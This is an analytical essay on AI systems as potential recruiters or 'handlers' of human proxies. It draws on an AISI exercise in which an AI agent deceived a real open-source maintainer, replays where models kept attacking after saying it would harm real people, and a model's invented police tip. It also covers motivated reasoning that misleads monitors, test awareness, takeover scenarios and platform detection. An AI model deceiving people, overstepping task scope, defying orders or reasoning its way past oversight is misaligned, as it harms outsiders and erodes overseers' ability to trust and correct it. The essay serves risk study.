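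If the deception had worked, the maintainer would have been an unwitting proxy. But unlike most such proxies, the maintainer could read the code and see that the agent's account of it was false. A courier sent to collect a parcel for an invented reason usually cannot check that reason. The maintainer's refusal is therefore weak evidence that people doing odd jobs would refuse too.

### Why did the agent do it?

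AISI says that the agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set it, and that deception was a by-product of its persistence. By this account, the misalignment was in how Mythos 5 pursued the task.

The task was hard, and a mistake by AISI made it harder. In several runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

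Open internet access made the attacks possible, and Willison found them "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the missing filters. In other recent incidents, models reached the internet by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which a misconfigured test environment let Claude models gain unauthorised access to real systems.

AISI had also not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access to something). It says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

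People interviewed by Scientific American interpreted the incident differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises the human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She compares the incident to the shortcuts machine-learning systems have long found, which achieve the stated goal in ways their designers did not want. Hobbhahn is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes, although the companies have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's point explains why the agent attacked something, but it explains less well why the agent kept pressing a maintainer outside the exercise for more than a day.

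John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a more specific cause, according to The Decoder. Developers train models on many kinds of task, and a model can learn different behaviour for each. Training on hacking challenges may reward a model only for finishing. When the model recognises a similar challenge, it may then pursue the goal single-mindedly, without the caution it learned in other tasks.

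If Schulman is right, the behaviour might be mostly confined to hacking exercises, and an agent that runs a shop would be less likely to invent people. The agents in AI Village provide some evidence against this, because they invented partnerships with charities while doing ordinary promotional work, although they did nothing as sustained as this agent did.

### Did it think the maintainer was real?

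In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the maintainer was a character in a fictional test. The agent had called its targets "personas". If it had good reason to think these targets were simulated, the incident would be mainly a failure of test design.

AISI researchers examined this in a follow-up study announced in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When the record of an agent's work becomes too long, software condenses it into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers produced such a summary from the original run, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change, and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real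 person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary in a simulator with no internet access, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, the researchers asked it direct questions about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16. (The researchers counted preparing for an attack as carrying on.)

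Constantin writes that Mythos 5 kept attacking after it was told that its targets were real. AISI's evidence for this comes from simulated replays, and does not show that anyone told the agent this in July. At least in the replays, a mistaken belief about whether the targets were real does not explain the behaviour.

The researchers also added a section that told the model not to attack, and it still carried on in 3 of 25 runs. It is worrying that the model ever disobeyed an explicit order, but the other 22 runs suggest that a clear instruction would have made a large difference, which supports AISI's earlier explanation.

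When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it took a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the organisers, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 17 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider. The lack of authorisation for such an attack is a good reason to stop, but this argument makes it a reason to continue.

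The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion would make it acceptable to finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

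This kind of reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads it may find a confident statement that nobody real is involved. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one of the company's own incidents for this reason.

### Other models in the same position

In replays of the July incident, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and actions depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

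Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would start such an attack on an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
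| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, so these rates apply to agents that are already stuck, not to ordinary use. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5's main stated reason for holding back was obstacles that a more capable model might get past.

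Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered an attack in these challenges, but both often continued the attack in the replays. This suggests that a model may continue a harmful plan it finds in its notes even if it would rarely start one itself.

In the simulations, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs and went on to influence a human reviewer in 11. It often ran out of room for its long reasoning before the test ended, so it might otherwise have influenced a reviewer in more runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities, and that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

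The models' awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might therefore behave differently on the real internet, but it was still breaking the rules of its task. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but they also raised the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or only better at recognising a test.

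### Anthropic's review, and METR's

Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. According to Constantin, the company called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and found that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. AISI's doubt about test awareness also applies to that finding.

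The two reviews broadly agree, but they are not fully independent, because Anthropic and AISI shared and discussed their findings as they worked. OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions, told Scientific American that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, which ran the TaskRabbit test, for an outside review. That review had not appeared when Järviniemi and colleagues published their study. A separate agreement between METR and Anthropic covers different incidents. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR had counted 44 cases in which a large AI company's agent did something its user did not want, escaped from a test environment or made up results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. AISI's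 researchers lacked this information when they tried to explain Mythos 5's reasoning.

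## What an AI handler would change, and what would limit its scale

Without being told to, Mythos 5 tried to use a stranger, but only to get some code approved. Human handlers have gotten people to commit arson and killings. Whether an AI system could do the same depends partly on what limited the human handlers. The table compares the cases. Its Gemini row is based on the Gavalas family's complaint, which no court has tested.

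| Case | Motive of the proxy | Knowledge of the purpose | Payment | Proof demanded | Usual failure | Fate of the handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State's online coaches | Belief | Full | Rare | Pledge video before the attack | Informants, incapable recruits | Airstrikes killed most of the prominent ones |
| El Money in London | Money | Knew it was arson, not why | Promised for the fires, never paid | Film of the fire | Bad footage, quick arrest | Unidentified |
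| Scandinavian gangs | Money, status, debt, fear | Knew the act, often not the motive | Up to €20,000 offered | None recorded | Early arrest, wrong victim | Few instigators arrested |
| RentAHuman customers | Money | Often only the task itself | Median of $25 offered | Photograph or video | Unfilled places, unpaid work | No known prosecutions |
| AI shop managers and event organisers | Wages, curiosity | Full (lawful work) | Wages for staff, none for volunteers | Little beyond people's reports | Invented facts, wrong orders | Lawful trials |
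| Gemini and Jonathan Gavalas | Fear, attachment | False beliefs | None | None | The truck did not exist | Family sued Google |
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer | Routine project work | Deceived | None | None needed | Maintainer recognised the malware | AISI ended every run |

No unwitting proxy in these cases completed a violent act. Amer Khayat's brother took the bomb out of Amer's luggage at Sydney airport, and Petro Pochynok ran away from the burning car in London. The sample may be misleading, because a courier could unknowingly help with a crime without anyone ever finding out. Still, deception seems better suited to errands than to violence, because a violent act makes its purpose obvious.

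Most of the human handlers stayed out of reach, except for Islamic State's coaches, who were exposed because they worked in a war zone. Replacing El Money with software would give the people behind the fires only limited extra protection, because distance and a false name already protected them.

### What a model would do better and worse

Kenneth Yeo argues in an article for RSIS that AI agents could run much of an extremist's recruitment, because an agent can break a broad goal into smaller tasks, hand them to other agents and track what they have done. Yeo calls such a system an "agentic proselytiser" and thinks it would free the recruiter to plan.

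Yeo compares this with Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian in Syria who became one of Islamic State's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia in 2015 and 2016. Wanndy attracted followers on Facebook and Telegram with his informal manner and claim to religious authority. He reportedly helped radicalise people involved in an attack on a Malaysian bar in June 2016. Few recruiters can give many people that much attention at once.

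Yeo doubts that agents would fundamentally change how people become extremists, but expects them to help recruiters reach more people. Each known case involves only part of the process. A media outlet that supports Islamic State appears to have used AI to transcribe and translate an announcement in 2023. In 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the group after long exchanges with chatbots, though Yeo thinks the chatbots mainly reinforced what they already believed. An agent would still have to make a credible first contact.

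The human cases also give reason for caution about how much a model would increase the scale of recruitment. Emanuel Lutchman found his own handler, and Roman Lavrynovych answered an advertisement, so neither handler had to search thousands of profiles. A model could write an advertisement and sort the replies in any language, but the advertisement would reach the same people whoever wrote it. A model that approached many strangers might also reach more people who would report it. Lutchman's handler could not tell a sincere contact from an FBI informant, and there is no trial evidence that a model would be better at this.

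Models have a clearer advantage in conversation. AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters did in the Oxford-led experiments. One model can also hold many conversations at once. The advantage is probably smaller when people are recruited with money, because £500 is worth the same whoever offers it. A model would probably do worse than a handler whose authority came from his own experience, as Junaid Hussain's did, or than a gang that can turn up at a teenager's door.

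*The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, a longer study by Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, found that the handlers more often encouraged people and connected them with other extremists than directed attacks. An AI handler would also be weaker at making these introductions, because it has no extremist contacts unless a group provides them.

A model giving someone a task can answer questions at any hour and translate as it goes, but it can't see the place any better than a coach in Raqqa could. It may also state invented details with confidence, and an unwitting proxy, unlike the baristas in Stockholm, would not know enough to correct them. Secrecy makes a proxy easier to recruit, but it also makes the model's errors more damaging to the plan.

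An AI handler would still depend on videos, photographs and the news to check the result. Software could go through hundreds of videos quickly, but no one has yet shown that models can spot a staged one. The handler could send a second person to look at the damage, as Russian military intelligence did in Lithuania, but it would also have to find, pay and trust that person.

An AI handler would change little about how people are paid. Krook notes that a user first has to give the agent card details or a login, and after that a person could make the transfer just as easily. The effect on loyalty is harder to judge. Gavalas kept returning to Gemini for weeks without being paid, so a chatbot can hold someone's attention through memory and constant availability. But no published case shows anyone creating such an attachment on purpose and then directing it reliably.

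### Money, accounts, memory and an aim

To do all of this work, an AI system needs money, accounts, memory that lasts for weeks and a goal that stays the same over many steps. It would get these from different sources in cases of misuse, misalignment and hijacking.

A person who misuses an agent can supply the money, the accounts and the aim, so the agent only has to comply and keep track of the work. Criminals have already used AI systems this way in cybercrime. Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, reports that one criminal used a swarm of agents to attack more than 100 companies. Krook describes an earlier campaign that Anthropic identified in November 2025. Chinese hackers used Claude against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases, with Claude working mostly autonomously.

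Krook also cites a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as people planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Both compliance and persistence therefore have precedents, but none of these cases involved an AI system hiring people to act in the physical world.

A misaligned model would have to get everything it needed on its own, without its developer or user noticing. Separate incidents have shown parts of this. In AISI's tests, one agent created accounts and kept to its plan for more than a day, and later agents used an earlier one's messages as a crude shared memory. An Alibaba model mined cryptocurrency during training, which is one way a model might try to get money, though there is no sign that it spent any. Krook describes another agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had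 rejected its code.

In *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, Alspach (2026) singles out the attempt to deceive real people as the new and troubling part of the AISI incident. But Mythos 5 was working on the task AISI had set. No known incident shows a model pursuing its own goal across separate tasks and using people to advance it.

A model inside an AI company might not need money or false accounts, because its ordinary work would already bring it into contact with staff. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes a misaligned model, working inside the company that developed it, that tries to sway employees' decisions so that it can escape its restrictions, perhaps after coming across compromising information about one of them. However, employees would be better placed than gig workers to notice that something was wrong.

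A hijacked agent starts with access to its owner's money, accounts and contacts, but the attacker may not keep control for long. A hidden instruction might make the agent send one message or post one task. To manage a proxy for weeks, the agent would have to retain the instruction while its owner kept using the agent, and each odd message or payment would give the owner a chance to notice.

"Hijacking" can also mean a different crime. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that Symantec researchers found an agent designed to run a whole cyberattack without human intervention. The hijacking here seems to be what security companies call LLMjacking, in which a thief uses someone else's access to a model. The thief gains computing power but not the trust of the owner's contacts. There is still no published case of a hijacked agent recruiting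 a human proxy.

### Human helpers in takeover scenarios

Writers who worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, often include human helpers in their scenarios. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay does not assume that the AI systems are cleverer than people. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

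People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky suggests that the AI systems might recruit allies to rent servers and buy property for them. These would look to the authorities like ordinary human property. The AI systems might also use threats to win over a few people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of AI companies. Karnofsky calls these details speculative, and the argument does not depend on any one of them.

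*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a rogue AI would need people until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, and would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. In one of its examples, an AI persuades a dictator to help in return for technological or political advantages. One such ally could help an AI more than thousands of people running errands.

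Others treat directing people as a normal part of what advanced AI would do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists giving directions to humans among the things a powerful AI could do remotely, alongside ordering materials and directing experiments. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he expects superintelligent systems to build a robot economy within months, perhaps with unskilled workers coached by AI as an intermediate step.

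In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra raises the possibility of an AI population that depends on only a thousand people for unskilled physical work, with the AI directing them through head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks such an arrangement could become possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people because the work is scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile. He also doubts that people would put up with it.

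Lee also objects that some of the necessary knowledge has never been written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on this work, and that a sufficiently capable system could learn by trial and error.

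The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* objects more generally that intelligence alone does not make people do what one wants. It cites Vladimir Putin, who has dictatorial power and still cannot simply get his way. An AI system working through a human front would also face the principal-agent problem, because the front could change sides, and a government could freeze the money.

The persuasion experiments count against the strongest version of this objection, since AI systems did change people's minds and get them to sign petitions. But most of the change in opinion faded within months, and a takeover would presumably need lasting cooperation. Lee's doubt is most convincing for helpers who know they are serving a hostile AI. Workers who thought they had a normal job would not have to agree to anything strange, and people in San Francisco and Stockholm already take instructions from AI managers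 for ordinary wages.

### A simple model of scale

Hundreds of millions of AI handlers would not produce hundreds of millions of human proxies, because the people they approach still have to agree. The following formula shows why:

completed acts = min(handlers × recruits each can manage, willing recruits) × completion rate

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. As an example with invented figures, suppose 10 handlers can each manage 5 recruits, 80 people are willing, and 40 percent of recruits complete the act. The handlers can manage only 50 of the 80 willing people, so the result is 50 × 0.4 = 20 acts.

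If AI lets each handler manage 50 recruits, the handlers could manage 500 people but would find only 80 willing ones, who would carry out 80 × 0.4 = 32 acts. Ten times the capacity therefore produces only 1.6 times as many acts. Capacity beyond eight recruits per handler makes no difference, because there are no more willing people to recruit.

| Invented scenario | Recruits used | Completed acts |
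|---|---|---|
| 5 recruits per handler | 50 | 20 |
| 50 recruits per handler | 80 | 32 |
| 50 per handler, but the extra 30 recruits are half as reliable | 80 | 26 |
| 50 per handler, and the completion rate falls to 0.25 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 per handler, and 160 people are willing | 160 | 64 |

The completion rate might fall if AI handlers were worse at screening recruits or gave them wrong information, and a drop from 0.4 to 0.25 would cancel the whole gain. The number of willing people matters just as much. Saving a recruiter's time has a limited effect once willing people run out, so Yeo's argument is most worrying where it concerns finding new sympathisers.

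The result also depends on the period over which acts are counted. Suppose each recruit acts only once and 20 more people become willing each month. With 5 recruits per handler, there are 20 acts in the first month, 20 in the second and 8 in the third. With 50 per handler, there are 32, 8 and 8. The total is 48 in both cases, and both continue at 8 a month. AI handlers would reach the same people sooner, which could still be dangerous because police would find 32 attacks in a month harder to deal with than 20.

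The formula leaves out a lot. It treats all acts as equally serious, although one bombing can do more harm than a hundred posters. It also assumes that handlers do not affect how many people are willing to act.

### Willing and deceived people

Nobody knows how many people would be willing to carry out a handler's tasks, because no dataset counts those who refused or never replied. ICCT identified 172 people behind Russia-linked incidents in four years, but this could mean that few people were willing or that the handlers approached few. The professional artists in El Money's paid graffiti project all pulled out, which suggests that some people show interest in an offer but later withdraw.

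Plenty of people seem willing to run lawful errands. Built In reports that RentAHuman had 130 applicants when its founders woke up after the launch, 1,000 workers the next day, and another 145,000 a day later. If an AI handler needed only harmless-looking errands, a lack of useful errands would probably limit its scale long before a lack of workers did.

A marketplace of this kind could also enlarge the pool of deceived people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* warns that workers may become accessories to fraud without knowing it. But applying for work on the site doesn't show that someone is willing to commit a crime, so the number of sign-ups should not be used in the formula as the number of willing recruits.

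Hardship could make more people willing to do something illegal, as the backgrounds of many of Russia's saboteurs and Sweden's child recruits suggest. Loneliness or mental illness might make others more open to a chatbot's influence, although the cases of Gavalas and Jaswant Singh Chail are too few to show how common this is.

The pool of potential recruits can also shrink. Islamic State lost much of its appeal when it lost its territory. A handler who never pays may get a bad reputation if recruits can talk to each other. Workers may become more suspicious of odd requests once they know that criminals or AI agents could be behind them. But people may also get used to taking instructions from software, and then a strange message from an AI system would no longer stand out.

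### Recruits who act only once

Handlers who abandon recruits after one job lose experience, because a recruit jailed after a mistake cannot do better next time and the next one starts from nothing. The Pioneer's *Man jailed for arson on homes linked to UK PM* suggests that the fires in London may have got little attention because Lavrynovych was bad at documenting them. He had worked for El Money for months by then, and a beginner might have done worse.

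An AI handler could record every conversation and share the records with its copies, so that it and its copies could learn from them even when the recruits learned nothing. Human organisations such as al-Qaeda have also kept records. But the AI's records would contain only what recruits reported, and recruits may lie, as Khaled Khayat did to his handler about why the aircraft plot had failed. A model might also draw the wrong lesson, as Gemini allegedly did when it treated each failed mission as proof of a conspiracy.

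A careful handler would probably choose the most reliable recruits first, so the table includes a scenario in which the extra 30 recruits are half as reliable. This reduces the gain from 1.6 times to 1.3 times. But it is doubtful that handlers can tell good recruits from bad ones, and Lutchman's handler barely tried. If a handler doesn't select for reliability, the first recruits would be no more reliable than the last.

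### Arrests and publicity

Arrests remove recruits and may also stop them from bringing in their friends. News of the arrests might deter others, especially if it also reports that the handler never paid. But if the handler remains free, each arrest does little more than create the need for a new recruit.

Publicity can help or hinder a handler. Coverage of the fires proved to El Money that the job was done, but people considering a similar offer could also read that Lavrynovych got seven years in prison and no money. Islamic State used attacks as propaganda, so one attack could attract the next recruit. RentAHuman grew fastest while it was in the news, although signing up for odd jobs carries little of the risk that might put people off a crime. In Sweden, the number of children suspected in murder cases rose despite many arrests and heavy coverage, but that does not show that publicity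 attracts children.

On these invented figures, changes in the number of willing people would matter more with AI handlers than with human ones. Human handlers who could manage only 50 people would obtain 20 acts whether frightening news reduced the number willing from 80 to 60 or publicity raised it to 100. AI handlers with room for 500 would go from 32 acts to 24 in the first case and to 40 in the second.

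## Detection signals and what platform monitoring has achieved

How many people a handler can use also depends on how soon somebody notices. Each of the five stages of a handler's work leaves a trace with a company, a friend or the police, but the trace is often too slight to worry them.

### Signals at each stage

The table lists signals that appear in court records and published research, with the people and companies who could see them.

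| Stage | Signal | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Vague, well-paid work from an employer nobody can check | The person who gets the offer, the messaging service or job marketplace, the AI developer if a model wrote the offer |
| Gaining agreement | Flattery and secrecy; a recruit who withdraws from work or family | The recruit, family and friends, the AI developer if a chatbot does the persuading |
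| Giving the task | Jobs that grow from harmless to criminal; talk of weapons or victims | The recruit, anyone the recruit tells, the messaging service if it can read the messages |
| Checking the result | Demands for film or photographs of a crime | The recruit, the messaging service if it can read the messages, police who later search the phone |
| Paying | Money from abroad, or from one source to unconnected people | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, police |

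Most of these signals can have innocent explanations. Many honest employers advertise vaguely, and many families send money across borders. A signal is stronger evidence when it appears with another, such as a vague job offer followed by a request to film a burning car.

OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the early signals in detail. OpenAI had banned a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users were drafting emails that offered American state officials, policy analysts and people in finance paid consulting for Nimbus Hub, a Hong Kong company. OpenAI thought the emails looked more like an approach by a foreign intelligence service than ordinary hiring. They praised the recipient's career, promised bonuses while staying vague about the work, and pressed for a video call. Genuine recruiters tend to move more slowly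 and to name a job, an employer and a normal salary that the candidate can check.

People close to a recruit may see the next signals. Roman Lavrynovych's online acquaintance suspected a catch but could not have known who was behind the jobs. Joel Gavalas noticed a change in his son Jonathan but had not seen Jonathan's conversations with Gemini.

### Why nobody sees the whole chain

In the London arson case, Telegram carried the advertisement and the messages, a shop's cameras recorded Lavrynovych buying white spirit, and any company that handled his earlier earnings saw a small payment. The police put the evidence together only after the fires.

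If the handler were an AI, the list would also include the model's developer. The developer can read what the user asks for and what the model writes, but usually can't see what happens to the text afterwards. For example, OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the Nimbus Hub emails or whether any recipient had replied.

In a romance scam described in the same report, the advertising platform, OpenAI, Telegram and the payment companies each saw only one part of the operation. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men. These led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT pressed them to complete "missions", each costing more than the last, which the men paid for by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of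 people a month, but most of its evidence is what the scammers themselves typed.

This is one of the closest published cases to large-scale AI-assisted handling, because the scammers found people, won their trust, set them tasks and kept records on each one. They wanted money, so they never had to get anyone to do something dangerous in the physical world.

A developer may see only part of how someone misuses AI. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that more of the people it was banning appeared to use several AI models. One developer might see the translation work while another sees the images.

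Companies can fill some of the gaps by passing on leads. A lead from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of a probably Russian user who wrote propaganda for African websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a different Cambodian scam network that a lead from WhatsApp exposed. OpenAI then shared further signals with other companies and the authorities. Cooperation over payments is harder. Kinga Redlowska, who studies illicit finance, points out in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that money moves faster than legal cooperation between countries.

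### What AI developers have found

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. The cases vary widely in size, and the one that began with a lead from Meta involved a single ChatGPT account.

Most of the cases concern scams, hacking or propaganda, but a few are closer to recruitment. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes users who wrote messages in the name of staff at three geopolitical organisations, much as the Nimbus Hub users did later. In the June 2025 threat report that first included this case, OpenAI also said it had banned accounts that seemed to belong to deceptive schemes for getting IT jobs. Those schemes deceived employers, rather than workers as a handler would.

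A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. Users in one group posed as Chinese immigrants in America and asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber that would encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about American failings. If he had done so without knowing who was behind the messages, he would have been acting much like an unwitting proxy, though the users wanted him only to speak, not to take physical action.

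None of these cases shows ChatGPT helping a handler get a physical crime committed. That is only mildly reassuring, because the reports concentrate on propaganda, fraud and hacking, and a developer is most likely to find the kinds of misuse it looks for. OpenAI also concluded that AI-written content did not decide which operations succeeded. The popularity of the accounts that posted it, or well-aimed advertising, seemed to matter more. If the same is true of recruitment, monitoring only the text a model produces may miss the signals that best predict success.

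Hackers used Claude to attack computer systems in a campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. An outside security company, Trend Micro, discovered a case involving Google's Gemini. Its *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who posed as an American veteran on a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025 he used Gemini to automate the channel, steal passwords and plan a cryptocurrency fraud. Trend Micro says it discovered his infrastructure in May 2026, about eight months after he began.

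The man also ran a chatbot that gave users a higher military-style rank for each group of friends they brought in. A handler could use a similar system to find recruits, but this one was not working when Trend Micro examined it. Trend Micro found that, despite the automation, he had broken into only 29 website administrator accounts and one company, and emptied one victim's cryptocurrency wallet.

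Developers also have to monitor their own models during tests. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one had a tip form. The instructions prohibited several risky actions, such as creating accounts, but not filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

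The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to detectives. If detectives had believed it, they might have spent days on a false lead from a model that had no apparent reason to mislead them. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). By comparison, AISI noticed its own runaway agents within about three days, thanks to a network alert. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

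### Messaging services, marketplaces and public warnings

Telegram says it blocked more than 15 million groups and channels in 2024. That September, a month after French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, it changed its terms so that it could give a suspect's phone number and IP address to authorities who make a valid legal request. It had previously promised to do this only in terrorism cases.

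The new terms help the police once they have a suspect, but do little to identify one. Lavrynovych answered El Money's advertisement in the same month Telegram changed its terms, and El Money was still giving him jobs the following May. The number of blocked channels is a poor measure of recruitment, because it covers every kind of banned content and one advertisement in an ordinary job chat can be enough to recruit someone.

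Telegram messages can help investigators identify more suspects after an arrest. In June 2026 the FBI was investigating a group that had allegedly bought weapons for an attack on a UFC fight. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office complaint in *United States v. Falkner* (2026), agents identified another suspect on 16 June, two days after the date of the fight, by reviewing the Telegram account of an alleged conspirator, Abraham Alvarez.

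Meta removes Facebook pages as well as passing on leads. In the African propaganda case, it took down several pages that posed as local news outlets. One had about 3,000 followers, but three others were new and had almost none, so Meta probably caught those before they had much effect.

Researchers saw no sign of screening on RentAHuman in February 2026, although seven simple rules would have flagged about a sixth of the postings. A marketplace has an advantage over a messaging service because it holds the task, the price and often the proof of completion in one place. It could compare all the tasks a customer posts there, which no individual worker can do, but it would not see tasks the customer posted elsewhere.

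Some authorities try to reach potential recruits before a handler does. German police and intelligence agencies ran a campaign in 2025 telling people not to become disposable agents. Ukraine's security service set up a Telegram bot for reporting offers of sabotage work. These measures rely on the potential recruit, the one person who sees the offer, the task and the promised payment. They are less likely to work on someone who already suspects the job is criminal and wants the money anyway.

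### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI had a warning about a user who later killed eight people. The company and its critics still disagree about whether OpenAI should have called the police.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without referring her to the police.

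O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had detected the account, and people then reviewed whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. The reviewers banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning". The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. OpenAI's threshold for a referral is an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Seek Your Sounds.

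Critics say the decision was closer than this suggests. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm of the Gavalas family's lawyer, roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested the claims, but OpenAI's internal records should show whether the team formally recommended a referral or only a few employees wanted one.

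The province also argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack, but that is hard to know. Van Rootselaar was still discussing possible targets in August 2025, two months after the ban, so the June conversations may not have contained a plan police could act on. But officers would not have needed a complete plan to ask whether she had access to guns, and they might have known things about her that OpenAI did not.

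In October 2026, American authorities arrested James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state who allegedly knew far more than OpenAI did. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. suspect conspired with Tumbler Ridge killer before and during attack* (2026), the FBI alleges that he gave the attacker advice, money and encouragement for months and tried to broadcast the shooting. The Associated Press' *Washington man conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026) reports that they had been in contact for six months. If the allegations are true, Bryant was the person best placed to warn the police, but he helped the attacker and did part of a human handler's work.

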